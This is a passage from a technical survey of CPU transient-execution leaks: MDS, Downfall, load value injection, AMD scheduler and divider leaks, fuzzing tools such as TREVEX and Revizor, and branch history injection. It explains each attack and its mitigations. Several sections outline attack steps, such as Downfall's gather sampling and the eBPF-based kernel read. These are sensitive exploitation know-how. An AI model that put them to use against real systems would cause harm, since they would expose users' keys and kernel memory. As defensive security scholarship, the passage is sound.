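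PTE inversion does not help here, because the attacker writes the entries. Hypervisors instead flush the L1 cache before they hand control to a guest. The flush also removes the guest's own data, and the Linux kernel documentation reports slowdowns of 1 to 50 per cent, depending on how often control switches between the guest and the hypervisor. By default, Linux skips the flush when the hypervisor has run only code that its developers have checked for secrets, though even that code can reveal the hypervisor's memory layout.

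Flushing also doesn't protect a victim on the core's other thread, because that thread immediately fills the cache again. An administrator can turn hyperthreading off, give each customer whole cores, or disable the hardware support for the second translation, which forces the hypervisor to check the guest's tables itself. All of these can reduce performance. Intel advertised gains of up to 30 per cent when it introduced hyperthreading.

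The Linux developers left hyperthreading on by default, and they acknowledge in their documentation that such systems remain vulnerable when they run untrusted guests. They argue that switching it off in an automatic update could break existing installations, and that cloud administrators have to judge their own risk. They also consider an attack from a web page extremely unlikely, because JavaScript cannot control page-table entries. Some systems therefore remained exposed after the patch because the developers judged the drawbacks of full protection too great, much as happened later with GhostRace.

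### Stale data from the processor's buffers

Meanwhile, Intel had announced processors that fixed both Meltdown and Foreshadow in hardware. These processors indicate the fix with a flag called RDCL_NO, and operating systems leave page-table isolation off when the flag is set. By early 2019, consumers could buy such chips in the Coffee Lake Refresh generation.

On 14 May 2019, several research groups and Intel disclosed the microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) attacks, which leak data from small buffers that hold values moving into or out of the cache.

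| Buffer | Normal use | Attacks disclosed in May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Fill buffer | Holds data arriving in the L1 cache from other caches or main memory | RIDL, ZombieLoad |
| Load port | Carries loaded data to the registers | RIDL |
| Store buffer | Holds writes until the cache can accept them | Fallout |

*ZombieLoad* (Schwarz, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2019) studied the fill buffer. A load that misses the L1 cache reserves an entry in this buffer. The entry is freed once the data arrives, but the data stays in it. If a later load faults, needs a microcode assist or otherwise has to be reissued, its first attempt may transiently return data that an earlier load left in the buffer.

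The team suspected, but could not prove, that the processor completes the problematic load quickly by accepting an entry when only part of the physical address matches. The result would resemble a use-after-free bug in software, where a program follows a pointer to memory that now holds something else. They saw the leak only on Intel processors and took this as a sign that the fault lies in Intel's implementation rather than in out-of-order execution itself.

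A Meltdown attacker must supply the secret's virtual address, and Foreshadow requires the secret's physical address to be in an invalid page-table entry. ZombieLoad lets an attacker read data without specifying its address. It leaks whatever the core happens to be loading, for any process and at any privilege level, including data that belongs to the other hardware thread. Page-table isolation and PTE inversion can't stop this leak because both work by controlling which addresses the attacker can reach.

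Without an address, the attacker also has to pick the secret out of a stream of unrelated values. Schwarz and colleagues used older side channels to learn when the victim was handling the secret and sampled the buffer at that moment. They also filtered the values with extra instructions inside the transient window, which kept much of the noise out of the cache. With these methods they leaked data between processes and between virtual machines, from the kernel, and from enclaves, including the sealing keys of the Intel enclave that signs attestation proofs.

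RIDL (rogue in-flight data load), from a team led by VUSec, also samples the fill buffer, along with the load ports. In one experiment, the team repeatedly started a program that reads Linux's password file, so that the file's contents kept passing through the buffers. They needed about a day to collect part of the administrator's password hash. That is far slower than Meltdown, but it may be fast enough for an attacker who can make the victim repeat the same operation.

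### Fallout and the repaired processors

Fallout, by Minkin and colleagues, tested whether kernel data was safe on the new Coffee Lake Refresh chips. It looked at writes instead of loads. When a program writes to memory, the processor puts the value and its address in the store buffer and carries on. A later load from the same address must receive the new value, so the processor compares each load's address with those of the waiting writes. To save time, it first compares only part of the address.

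When part of a load's address matches that of a waiting write and the load is bound to fail, the processor passes on the written value even though the full addresses differ. An attacker can therefore issue a faulty load to an unrelated address and receive what the kernel has just written. Because the attacker chooses the partial address to match, Fallout can target a particular write, which gives the attacker more control than ZombieLoad does. Fallout also uses the store buffer to find the kernel's location in memory, which operating systems randomise to make other attacks harder.

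Every Intel generation tested in the Fallout paper leaked, and Coffee Lake Refresh leaked more readily than its predecessors. The hardware fix for Meltdown protects data at the address a load asks for, but in Fallout the protected value sits at a different address. The paper suggests that the changes made for Meltdown may have worsened the new leak by altering how the chip handles failing loads. AMD, ARM and IBM investigated and reported that their processors were not affected.

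Schwarz, Canella and colleagues (2019) similarly argued in *Store-to-Leak Forwarding* that Meltdown-resistant chips still needed software fixes that operating systems had already switched off on them. Their different attack combined the store buffer with the processor's cache of address translations and used a simple Spectre gadget to leak arbitrary data from memory.

The hardware repair is thus an instance fix, like page-table isolation, although it changes the faulty part of the chip. Intel corrected what happens when a load fails a check on the data it requests, but the processor could still pass other data to a failing load.

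### Clearing the buffers

Intel's remedy for existing chips was to clear the buffers before an attacker could sample them. A microcode update extended VERW, an old and little-used instruction that checks whether a program may write to a memory segment, so that it also overwrites the fill buffers, the store buffer and the load ports. The kernel executes VERW just before returning to a program, and a hypervisor does so before entering a guest. Code that then runs on the same hardware thread should find no data left by whatever ran before it.

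Clearing removes the stale data without changing how failing loads behave. Like the L1 flush, it does little against the neighbouring thread, which keeps putting fresh data into the shared fill buffer. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that the only workaround was to disable hyperthreading and clear the buffers at every switch. Intel rated the flaws low to medium in severity and disagreed that users should generally disable hyperthreading. Newer Intel processors also included hardware fixes for MDS.

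TSX asynchronous abort, made public on 12 November 2019, was the first attack to get past these repairs. TSX is an Intel extension that lets a program group several memory operations into a transaction, so that they take effect together or not at all. If another thread interferes, the processor aborts the transaction, and a load still in progress can transiently receive stale data from the same buffers as in MDS. The attack sidestepped the hardware repair for MDS in Cascade Lake server chips, because that repair dealt with loads that fault or need an assist, and an aborted load does neither. Intel offered microcode for turning TSX off and advised clearing the buffers on these newer chips, as older chips already did.

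*CacheOut* (2020) bypasses VERW buffer clearing. The kernel clears the buffers as intended, but the victim's data remains in the L1 cache, which VERW does not empty. The attacker then loads enough data to push the victim's line out of that cache. The evicted line often passes through a fill buffer, where the attacker samples it with a TSX abort. By choosing which part of the cache to fill, the attacker also regains some control over what to read. The attack worked between processes, between virtual machines, and against the kernel and enclaves. Clearing a buffer at a switch protects data only if nothing can refill it afterwards, and no correction to VERW alone would have ensured that. Intel responded with further microcode, and switching off TSX removes this method of sampling.

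CROSSTalk, which VUSec disclosed in June 2020, also got around the existing defenses. Earlier attacks of this kind required the attacker and victim to share a core. But some instructions, including RDRAND, which supplies random numbers, fetch their results from outside the core through a staging buffer that all cores share. An attacker on another core can execute an instruction that copies old contents of the staging buffer into its own fill buffer, then sample them there. VUSec recovered a signing key from an enclave on a different core after the enclave had made just one signature. VERW did not clear the staging buffer, and turning hyperthreading off didn't help because the attacker and victim were on different cores. Intel's microcode update made RDRAND and two related instructions block access to the staging buffer until they had overwritten their results, which slowed them down. Intel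 left other instructions that use the buffer unprotected because it judged that their results are rarely secret.

In June 2022 Intel described a set of flaws called MMIO stale data. MMIO, or memory-mapped input and output, controls devices by reading and writing special memory addresses. Some of these operations are narrower than the buffers they pass through, and the unused part can carry old data from shared buffers outside the core into a core's fill buffer. The flaws themselves only move the data there, and the attacker then samples it as in MDS. The attacker needs direct access to a device's addresses, which ordinary programs lack but a cloud customer's virtual machine may have. This too was a sidestep, and part of the remedy was to clear the fill buffer with VERW in more situations, including on some chips that had not needed it before.

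None of the four fits well as an implementation fault, although the TSX case depends on what one thinks the hardware repair was meant to cover. Cascade Lake chips set a flag indicating that they are not vulnerable to MDS. Intel counts TSX asynchronous abort as a separate flaw, so the flag was correct under Intel's definition. A customer who took the flag to mean that the buffers no longer leaked would say that the repair had failed.

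### Load value injection

In March 2020 several researchers who had worked on Foreshadow and Fallout disclosed load value injection, which reverses the data flow of MDS, where the attacker's failing load receives the victim's stale data. The attacker first puts a chosen value into a buffer, then makes one of the victim's loads fault or need an assist. That load transiently receives the attacker's value, and the victim's own code then uses it.

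Suppose the victim loads a pointer and then reads the memory it points to. If the attacker's value replaces the pointer, the victim transiently reads an address the attacker chose, with the victim's permissions. Other code in the victim, called a disclosure gadget, then has to leave a trace of the result in the cache. The attack starts with a failing load, as Meltdown does, but needs a gadget in the victim, as Spectre does.

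Clearing buffers before execution returns to the attacker cannot prevent this, because the attacker is injecting data rather than reading it. Even a processor that returns zero for every failing load is vulnerable. Returning zero would end all leaks through the attacker's own loads, but a victim that expected a pointer will transiently follow the zero to address 0, where an attacker who controls the page tables can place data.

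The attacker has to make the victim's loads fail at the right moment. This is hard against ordinary programs, but SGX is designed to protect enclaves even from a hostile operating system, which can make their loads fault at will. For enclaves, the researchers proposed adding LFENCE, the barrier developers already used against variant 1, after potentially every load instead of only after selected bounds checks. In their tests, this slowed enclave code by a factor of 2 to 19. Intel released compiler support for it and let outside developers decide whether their enclaves needed it.

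### The order of discovery

The dates on which researchers reported these attacks to Intel do not suggest that each patch provoked the next attack, although the publication dates do.

| Finding | Reported to Intel | Made public |
|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, enclave form | 3 January 2018 | 14 August 2018 |
| Leak of uncacheable memory, later traced to the fill buffer | 28 March 2018 | 14 May 2019 |
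| RIDL | September 2018 | 14 May 2019 |
| TSX asynchronous abort | September 2018, in VUSec's account | 12 November 2019 |
| Leak from the staging buffer (CROSSTalk) | September 2018; across cores, July 2019 | June 2020 |
| Fallout | 31 January 2019 | 14 May 2019 |
| Load value injection | 4 April 2019 | March 2020 |
| ZombieLoad, main attack | 12 April 2019 | 14 May 2019 |

According to the discoverers' website, *Foreshadow*, a team at KU Leuven found the attack without knowing of Meltdown and reported it on 3 January 2018, the day Meltdown became public. A second team reported it independently on 23 January. Neither team had set out to defeat page-table isolation. That bypass emerged later, when Intel's engineers looked for the cause of the enclave leak and found forms of the attack that threaten kernels and virtual machines.

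TSX asynchronous abort is an even clearer case. VUSec says that its RIDL report of September 2018 already included exploits for it, and that Intel overlooked them when preparing the fixes of May 2019. If so, the attack that appeared to defeat the new protection predated it. Intel also knew about load value injection and the staging-buffer leak before users received the buffer clearing. The delay in publishing them reflects how long Intel needed to prepare repairs more than how quickly attackers can find a way around them.

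An attack that still works after a patch shows that the patch was narrower than the flaw, even if the attack was found first. But given the dates, we can't count every later disclosure as a new failure of the previous fix, or use the intervals between disclosures to estimate how long a fix lasts. Fallout and CacheOut are better evidence of attackers responding to fixes. In Fallout, Minkin and colleagues chose to study the repaired processors, and CacheOut includes a step designed to refill buffers that the kernel has cleared.

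In March 2018 members of the ZombieLoad team sent Intel the earliest MDS report, with a program that read memory the cache never holds. On 30 May they told Intel that they attributed the leak to the fill buffer. Their experiments gave the same result with Foreshadow, so flushing the L1 cache could not fully fix it. Operating systems and hypervisors adopted that fix in August 2018, and the public learned of the fill-buffer leak nine months later.

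## Downfall and later data-sampling leaks

By 2022 Intel sold processors with hardware repairs for Meltdown, Foreshadow, microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) and load value injection. Operating systems no longer needed the workarounds that slowed earlier chips, and people commonly believed that manufacturers now knew how to stop invalid memory accesses from leaking data. Daniel Moghimi's *Downfall* (2023) showed that the repaired chips still leaked data, this time from a buffer that no earlier attack had used.

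### The gather instruction

A vector register holds several values, such as sixteen four-byte numbers, so that one instruction can process them all. The gather instruction fills a vector register with values scattered in memory. The program supplies a base address, a list of offsets, and a mask that selects which elements to fetch. With a base of 1,000 and offsets of 0, 144 and 96, gather reads from addresses 1,000, 1,144 and 1,096.

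Fetching the elements one at a time would be slow. A processor can instead skip the masked elements, fetch several others at once, and reuse a cache line that contains more than one of them. An Intel patent also describes keeping the elements already fetched if something interrupts the instruction halfway. All of this requires temporary storage. Moghimi found that gather uses a buffer that both hardware threads of a core share with many other vector instructions, and Intel confirmed this. His basic attack works as follows:

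1. The attacker's program starts a slow read from main memory, which gives the instructions behind it more time to run transiently.
2. It executes a gather on memory that the processor may not cache, so the requested data arrives late.
3. Gather passes four bytes of old data from the buffer to the next instructions, which use them to load particular cache lines.
4. The processor discards this work, and the attacker recovers the four bytes by timing reads.

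On an eleventh-generation Intel laptop processor (Tiger Lake), this leaked 809 four-byte values per second from a program on the core's other thread. Faulting addresses also worked, as in earlier attacks. Moghimi then found that, after a longer series of slow reads and an atomic instruction, gather leaked old data even while reading ordinary cached memory that the attacker was allowed to read.

To find out which instructions put data in the buffer, he generated test cases for nearly every instruction that reads or writes memory. Of the 15,523 cases that ran without error, 7,380 leaked. These used 850 different instructions, including vector reads, AES encryption instructions, and fast memory copies. Ordinary loads did not leak directly, but the instructions that save and restore a program's registers did. A value in a register could therefore reach the buffer whenever the operating system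 interrupted the program.

Downfall bypasses both buffer clearing and the hardware fixes for MDS. Moghimi cleared the processor's buffers with VERW and flushed the L1 cache before attacking from the same thread, but all four Intel generations he tested still leaked, some faster than before. VERW clears the buffers involved in the earlier attacks, but not the vector buffer.

### Keys, kernel memory and enclaves

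In his most complete attack, Moghimi stole encryption keys from another virtual machine. The victim ran on one thread of a core, using the standard OpenSSL program to continuously encrypt random data with AES, while the attacker ran on the other thread. AES expands its key into a series of round keys and loads them again for every block of data. Because the round keys repeat while the data changes, the attacker can identify the keys by how often they appear.

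The attacker sampled each eight-byte half of the round keys for five seconds, dropped values that appeared fewer than 16 times, and combined the rest into candidate keys. On average this left about 170 candidates for a 128-bit key and 65,000 for a 256-bit key, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. In tests with 100 keys of each length, the first attempt recovered every 128-bit key and 86 of the 256-bit keys. The attacker did not need to use cryptanalysis or study OpenSSL's source code. However, a victim that encrypts continuously on the same core as the attacker is a favourable target. Constantin-Sukul, Gammelgaard and colleagues later explored the same technique against private keys in post-quantum cryptography.

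In a second experiment, the attacker chose which kernel data to read, which most MDS attacks do not allow. The processor's fast copy instruction transiently fetches up to 128 bytes more than the program requested, even when the requested length is zero. If the kernel finds that a copy request is out of range and sets its length to zero as a safeguard, the processor still brings the out-of-range data into the vector buffer, where the attacker samples it. Moghimi read a 238-byte string from the Linux kernel this way in an average of 1.37 seconds.

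However, he had added the vulnerable code to the kernel himself. The kernel's source contains 25,992 calls to the standard copying function, and he did not say how many of them an attacker could reach with a suitable address. As with variant 1, the attack works on a real target only if the target already contains the right code.

To attack SGX, Moghimi used an older Kaby Lake processor with hyperthreading switched off and the latest microcode installed. In this configuration, Intel's attestation reports an enclave as having the highest security level, and the processor clears its buffers and L1 cache on leaving the enclave. Acting as a hostile operating system, he paused an enclave just after it had loaded its sealing key into a vector register. He then made the enclave's code page non-executable, so that every attempt to resume failed at the same instruction. Each failed attempt saved and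 restored the registers, which put the key back into the vector buffer.

He sampled each of the key's four parts for ten seconds. Unrelated register values sometimes appeared more often than the key, so he repeated the attack until all the parts looked random, as a key should. Sealing keys protect the attestation key that Intel's enclaves store on disk, so Downfall, like Foreshadow, threatened the proofs that an enclave runs on genuine hardware.

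Moghimi also reversed the attack, as load value injection does with MDS. The attacker fills the buffer with chosen values, and a gather in the victim's code transiently uses them as memory offsets. In a test program, this leaked 8,734 bytes per second. He made the victim's gather read uncacheable memory to aid the injection, so the leak would probably be slower against real software.

### The fix and its cost

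Moghimi reported the flaw to Intel on 24 August 2022, and Intel asked him to keep it secret for a year. Intel's microcode update stops gather from passing transient results to later instructions. Data still enters the vector buffer, but an attacker can no longer read it through gather. Unlike clearing the buffer, this protects against an attacker on the neighbouring thread. The update also stops the injection attack, which depends on the same forwarding. It blocks every attack that goes through gather, but would not block an attack through another instruction found to read the same buffer.

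Later instructions now have to wait for gather to finish, so programs that use it heavily slow down most, while those that rarely use it should lose little speed. Intel warned of up to 50 per cent overhead for some workloads. Independent Linux benchmarks published in the same week showed performance losses of up to 39 per cent in programs that heavily use vector instructions. For processors without the new microcode, Linux developers added code that can switch off AVX, the family of vector instructions that includes gather.

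In November 2023, buyers filed a class action against Intel in federal court in San Jose, California. They alleged that outside researchers had warned Intel in 2018 about leaks through its vector instructions, and that the company kept selling vulnerable processors for years. If the 2018 reports described the same flaw, Downfall would resemble TSX asynchronous abort, which VUSec says it reported more than a year before Intel fixed it. But Intel would not have learned about the specific buffer Downfall exploits from a general warning that vector instructions can leak.

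Intel says its newer Alder Lake, Raptor Lake and Sapphire Rapids processors were never vulnerable to Downfall. Moghimi thought this was a side effect of a substantial redesign rather than a security decision. He saw no leak in preliminary tests on an AMD Zen 2 processor.

### Register files and schedulers

Two of those three newer generations, Alder Lake and Raptor Lake, soon needed another fix. In March 2024 Intel disclosed register file data sampling, which affects its small Atom cores. Both generations combine such cores with larger ones. The register file is the physical storage behind the registers that programs use, and it can hold values from a program that ran earlier on the same core. An attacker can infer some of these values but cannot choose which.

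Intel extended VERW again, this time to clear the register files. The affected cores run only one thread each, so clearing at each switch works better than it did against MDS on processors with hyperthreading.

AMD's processors were not vulnerable to the original Meltdown or MDS, but in July 2025 AMD disclosed the transient scheduler attacks, which affect its Zen 3 and Zen 4 designs. To save time, these processors schedule instructions that depend on a load before the load has finished. Sometimes the load is not ready, and those instructions briefly receive invalid data. This data comes from the L1 cache in one form of the flaw and from the store queue, which holds pending writes, in another. The processor then repeats the load and gives the instructions the correct value.

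Such a load raises no exception, and the processor does not have to discard all later instructions. The invalid data cannot leave the usual trace in the cache, because loads and stores that depend on it do not access memory. But it can still affect how long other instructions take, and an attacker may be able to infer the data from that timing. A defence that checked only for faults or cache traces would miss the leak. AMD fixed the flaw with new microcode and the VERW instruction, much as Intel had done for MDS.

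### Automated searches

Transynther, an existing tool that generates random attack code to search for Meltdown-type leaks, had not found Downfall because it never generated a gather instruction. When Moghimi modified it to test only gather, it rediscovered the flaw within 1,000 tests. Such a tool can find unfamiliar leaks, but only among the instructions and conditions its designers include.

The transient scheduler attacks came out of such a search. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2026) criticised software defences against these leaks as ad hoc and always reacting to the latest attack. They extended Revizor, a Microsoft testing tool, to programs that cross a security boundary, such as the one between a program and the kernel. Revizor runs short random programs on a real processor and compares the traces they leave with a contract, a model of what the processor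 may reveal. A difference that the contract does not permit is a possible leak. A conference had accepted the paper for 2025, but an embargo delayed it.

Revizor can also test fixes. Microsoft credits the tool with finding a leak, made public in 2023, in the integer division unit of AMD's first Zen processors. A division by zero could transiently return a value that depended on an earlier division, even one by the kernel. Linux developers responded by adding a harmless division that overwrites the old value. When the Revizor team tested this extra division in two places, only the earlier placement, which the main version of Linux uses, stopped the leak.

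A tool that depends on a contract is limited by how well someone can specify the processor's proper behaviour. Daniel Weber, Fabian Thomas and colleagues at the German research centre CISPA designed *TREVEX* (2026) to need no contract, processor design files or software emulator. It looks for data that moves unexpectedly from one program to another during transient execution.

According to SecWest's *TREVEX and VVI* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the work, the tool runs an attacker and a victim on the two threads of a core. Both execute the same instruction, or a related one, so the victim is likely to leave data in whatever hidden storage the attacker's instruction uses. The researchers don't need to know where that storage is. The attacker's instructions then encode their transient result in the cache. An operation on fixed inputs has only one correct result, so if a second value appears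 in the cache, the processor must have briefly used an incorrect one.

SecWest reports that the team tried about 14,000 instructions on each processor, running 100 test cases per instruction 100 times each. These roughly 140 million executions took 25 hours per chip. The team tested 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese manufacturer Zhaoxin, and the tool reliably found the known flaws on affected machines.

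Its main new discovery was floating point divider state sampling, which affects AMD's Zen and Zen+ processors. The floating-point divider, which handles fractional numbers, can leak data from an earlier division by another program. The extra division that Linux added in 2023 used the integer divider, so it did not clear the floating-point one. The 2023 repair thus fixed only one instance of the wider problem of dividers that pass on old values.

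*TREVEX* showed that an ordinary program, and even a malicious website, could leak data from other security domains, including the operating system. AMD (2026) rated the flaw's severity at 2.0 out of 10 because the leaked data is limited in form and privileged code seldom uses floating-point operations. Both assessments can be right, because an attacker who crosses an important security boundary may still find little useful data. The flaw affects machines with or without two threads per core. AMD's remedy is a processor setting that the operating system turns on.

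### A new trigger for floating-point value injection

On AMD processors from the first Zen to Zen 5, *TREVEX* also found a new way to trigger floating-point value injection, a flaw VUSec disclosed in 2021. Some calculations involve denormal numbers, which are so close to zero that the processor stores them in a special format and needs a microcode assist to handle them. Before the assist supplies the right answer, later instructions can transiently receive a wrong one.

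SecWest explains how VUSec exploited this in Firefox. The browser's JavaScript engine stores numbers and pointers in the same 64-bit format and uses the highest bits to tell them apart. An attacker's script performs a division whose wrong transient result looks like a pointer to a string. When the script reads the string's length, the processor follows the false pointer to an address the attacker chose.

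The 2021 demonstrations used denormal inputs. In the new version, both inputs are normal numbers of around 10<sup>−269</sup>, and their product is too small for the processor to represent. This also requires an assist, and the processor again passes on a wrong value before the assist.

AMD (2026) did not issue a new vulnerability number. It stated that the variant falls within the 2021 flaw, because the existing descriptions do not specifically require denormal inputs, and that its earlier guidance remains valid. SecWest agrees that the guidance is valid as written. AMD had recommended two processor settings, one that treats denormal inputs as zero and one that replaces results that are too small with zero. Using both settings stops the new variant, but using the input setting alone does not.

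Browsers can't use these settings, because JavaScript requires standard arithmetic. Mozilla instead made Firefox check each floating-point result before storing it in the shared format, and mask any that could be mistaken for a pointer. This check doesn't depend on what caused the wrong result, so it should also stop the new version of the Firefox attack. It would not help if, for example, other code used the wrong number as an array index. A defence that only looked for denormal inputs would miss the new trigger. SecWest believes many developers built such narrower defences, but it reports no test in which the new trigger defeated one. Whether AMD's old guidance is enough therefore depends on how each developer followed it.

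### Whether Meltdown-type flaws are tractable

Randal calls exception-based leaks such as Meltdown tractable, meaning that designers can now prevent them in new processors with reasonably little performance loss. Discoveries since 2023 show where that claim holds.

| Leak | Made public | Source of the old data | Main processors affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 2 register leak | July 2023 | Vector registers | AMD Zen 2 |
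| Downfall | August 2023 | Vector buffer | Intel sixth to eleventh generation |
| Divider state sampling | August 2023 | Integer divider | AMD's first Zen |
| Register file data sampling | March 2024 | Register files | Intel Atom cores, including those in Alder Lake and Raptor Lake |
| Transient scheduler attacks | July 2025 | L1 cache and store queue | AMD Zen 3 and Zen 4 |
| Floating point divider state sampling | April 2026 | Floating-point divider | AMD Zen and Zen+ |

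These six leaks support Randal so far. None of them revives the original Meltdown, in which a program could read the contents of a kernel address it chose. Fixing them didn't require developers to search every program for dangerous code, as fixing variant 1 does, because microcode or the operating system could protect all programs at once. Only the Downfall fix was known for large slowdowns.

But her remedy, to let no later instruction use data until the permission check succeeds, would not have prevented Downfall. In the attack's most general form, the gather instruction reads memory that the attacker is allowed to read, so the check succeeds. The leak occurs because gather passes leftover data to later instructions before the right data arrives. The transient scheduler attacks don't need a failed check either. To prevent both, a processor must never pass on leftover data, and its designers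 have to enforce that in every buffer, register file and divider. "Tractable" is a fair description of leaks that begin with an exception, but new kinds of leftover-data leaks have continued to appear.

AMD's *Cross-Process Information Leak* explains that Zen 2 processors sometimes fail to set part of a vector register to zero, so the register may contain another program's data. An attacker can read it directly, without timing the cache. The flaw exposes data as a Meltdown-type attack does, but it looks more like an ordinary design error.

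No major manufacturer has avoided every leak of this kind. AMD had an early advantage over Intel, but four of the six leaks in the table affect AMD processors. Intel's Sapphire Rapids server chips are not vulnerable to Downfall and contain none of the Atom cores that leak from their register files. GCVE's *Exposure of Sensitive Information during Transient Execution* includes a record of another Intel leak, from February 2026, in the technology that protects virtual machines from their own hypervisor. The record doesn't identify the mechanism, so it is unclear whether this leak is evidence against Randal. She notes that only ARM appears to have formally proved that some of its processors are immune to Meltdown. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a failure to find an attack, though it covers only the leaks it defines.

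The *TREVEX* results offer some evidence that newer hardware is better protected. On AMD's processors, the new leak of another program's data that the tool found appeared only in the two oldest Zen designs. Zen 5 was affected by the floating-point injection variant, which supplies a wrong value rather than another program's data. SecWest also lists three findings on Intel processors under the label "Zero-at-ret", but doesn't describe them as leaks of another program's data. However, *TREVEX* detects leaks through the cache, and the transient scheduler attacks show that a processor can leak leftover data without leaving a trace there.

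## Branch history injection and the limits of isolating the branch predictor

Intel and Arm designed new processors to resist Spectre variant 2, the attack on indirect branches, by isolating the branch predictor so that a user program could no longer train it to misdirect the kernel. Researchers then found that a program could still misdirect the kernel through a part of the predictor that Intel and Arm had left shared, and later that it could cause the kernel's own code to train the predictor.

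### Sending the kernel to the wrong address

For years Linux used an indirect branch to handle system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The kernel looked up each call's number in a table of addresses and jumped to the address it found. If the table entry was not in the cache, the processor predicted the destination from the branch target buffer and started executing there.

Before any fixes, an attacker could exploit such a branch like this:

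1. The attacker finds a disclosure gadget somewhere in the kernel's code.
2. In their own program, they repeatedly run an indirect branch that the predictor cannot tell apart from the kernel's, and make it jump to the gadget's address each time.
3. They put the address of a secret in a register that the gadget uses, and make a system call.
4. The kernel reaches its indirect branch. The processor predicts the gadget's address and transiently runs the gadget with the kernel's permissions, which leaves the usual trace in the cache.

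Variant 2 lets an attacker start transient execution almost anywhere in the kernel, whereas a mispredicted `if` can only lead down the wrong one of two paths. The attacker can start halfway through a function, past the checks at its beginning, so adding barriers after suspicious bounds checks does not help much.

### Retpoline removes the prediction

Google's engineers answered in January 2018 with retpoline, a way of compiling indirect branches so that the processor never consults the branch target buffer for them. The compiler replaces each indirect jump with a sequence like this:

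```
1      call set_target
2  trap:
3      pause
4      jmp trap
5  set_target:
6      (overwrite the saved return address with the real destination)
7      ret
```

The call on line 1 saves the address of line 2 as the return address in two places, the program's stack in memory and the processor's return stack buffer. Line 6 changes only the copy in memory. At line 7, the processor uses the buffer to predict the return and transiently jumps to line 2, where it runs a harmless loop. Once it has read the real destination from the stack, it discards the transient work and continues at that destination.

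With retpoline, the processor still mispredicts, but always into the loop, so nothing an attacker puts in the branch target buffer affects where it goes. According to *Branch History Injection* (Barberis, Frigo and colleagues, 2022), retpoline can eradicate variant 2, but it does so by giving up all indirect branch prediction in the protected code. It also makes the processor worse at predicting ordinary returns. Retpoline fixes the whole class of attacks that poison indirect jumps and calls only if return predictions always come from the return stack buffer, and Retbleed showed in 2022 that they don't.

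AMD at first recommended putting an LFENCE barrier before the ordinary jump, which slowed programs less than the generic retpoline. The barrier makes the processor fetch the jump's destination first, so the processor has very little time to run instructions from a wrongly predicted address. While investigating branch history injection, AMD found that this was sometimes still enough time for an attack, and it switched its recommendation to the generic retpoline.

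### Labels on the predictions

Intel released its first hardware control, Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (IBRS), as a microcode update. The kernel had to write to a special register every time it took over from a program, which was so slow that Linux preferred retpoline even on chips that supported IBRS. Newer processors have an enhanced version, eIBRS, which the kernel switches on once at boot.

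Intel has published little about how eIBRS works inside. Barberis and colleagues model it as a label on each entry in the branch target buffer, recording whether the entry came from a user program or a kernel, and whether that code ran on the host machine or in a guest virtual machine. When the kernel needs a prediction, the processor uses only entries the kernel created, so it ignores entries that an attacker trains from their own program. Arm's equivalent is CSV2.

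By version 5.14, Linux relied on eIBRS instead of retpoline on Intel processors from the Cascade Lake generation onward. Windows and the hypervisors Xen and KVM did the same. The switch recovered the speed lost to retpoline, because the processor could again predict the kernel's indirect branches. But retpoline had protected the kernel by removing those predictions, while eIBRS relied on the processor to separate them correctly from those of less privileged code.

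### The shared history

The same indirect branch may go to different places depending on how the program reached it, so processors also take account of the route. The branch history buffer holds a number computed from the addresses of the latest branches. The processor combines it with the address of the current branch to get a tag,

tag = *f*(history, branch address),

and looks for an entry with that tag in the branch target buffer.

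Barberis and colleagues suspected that Intel and Arm had labelled the predictor's entries but left the branch history shared because sharing it improves prediction. The kernel's entry code follows the same path for every system call, so only the branches that the program ran beforehand can help the processor guess which call is coming.

To test this, they ran one series of branches before one system call and a different series before another, so that the predictor learned to associate each series with its call. Then they ran the first series before the second call. The processor predicted the first call's handler in more than 95 per cent of attempts on every isolation-protected Intel and Arm device they tried. The user program had chosen among correctly labelled destinations that the kernel had already used, without inserting one of its own.

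This alone offers an attacker only the places where one particular branch has been before. On the Intel chips, however, the team could make two different kernel branches share a tag by changing nothing but the history. They did not need to know the function *f*. On one group of chips the tag behaved as though it had 14 unpredictable bits, so a random history has a 1 in 16,384 chance of matching. After *n* attempts, the chance of at least one match is

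1 − (1 − 2<sup>−14</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is about 40 per cent for 8,000 attempts and 85 per cent for 32,000. Newer chips had 17 such bits, which means eight times as many attempts on average. A history that worked once kept working, and one found on a desktop chip also worked on a server chip of the same generation.

The kernel runs its own branches between the system call and the target, and these gradually push the attacker's out of the history. But the newer chips keep a history of 66 branches, and controlling the oldest 8 is enough to force a match, so an attacker can still reach indirect branches up to 58 branches into the kernel.

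### From a packet filter to kernel memory

For a complete attack the team still needed a gadget, and Linux let them supply one. eBPF is a facility for loading small programs into the kernel, for instance to filter network packets. The kernel checks each program and compiles it to machine code. Most distributions then allowed ordinary users to load eBPF programs of a restricted kind. The attack had five steps:

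1. The attacker loads an eBPF filter that can serve as a gadget, and sends a packet to make the kernel run it.
2. The kernel reaches the filter through an indirect branch, so the processor stores the filter's address in an entry with a kernel label.
3. The attacker's program runs a chain of jumps that produces a matching history, and makes a system call.
4. At the branch that dispatches system calls, the tag matches the filter's entry. The processor transiently runs the filter instead of the call's handler.
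5. The filter expects one of its registers to point to a description of a network socket. On this path the register points to the saved contents of the user's registers. The filter takes a number that the attacker put there for an address, reads kernel memory at that address, and leaves a trace in the cache.

On an Intel i7-10700K with an unmodified kernel, the exploit took an average of 22 seconds to prepare the cache and 13 seconds to find a usable branch history. It then read kernel memory at 160 bytes per second with an error rate of about 1 per cent.

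Branch history injection is an implementation fault if eIBRS was meant to stop user code from having any control over kernel predictions, since the chips didn't do that. If eIBRS was meant only to keep user-trained destinations out of the kernel, the chips did so, and the attack is a bypass. Barberis and colleagues call it a design flaw, and "bypass" fits better than "implementation fault" because the attack worked even though the predictor's labels were all correct.

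They also built a version in which an eBPF program produced the matching history inside the kernel, using none of the user's history, and it leaked at the same rate. Isolating the history too would therefore not have been enough, at least while attackers could load eBPF programs.

### Disabling eBPF, and the gadgets already in the kernel

The team recommended going back to retpoline. Intel instead suggested, as a first defence, that Linux disable eBPF for unprivileged users by default, and the Linux developers did so. Intel also described ways to clear the history and advised adding barriers to gadgets as people found them. AMD's chips, which used a form of retpoline, were not affected. Arm published five remedies for its various designs.

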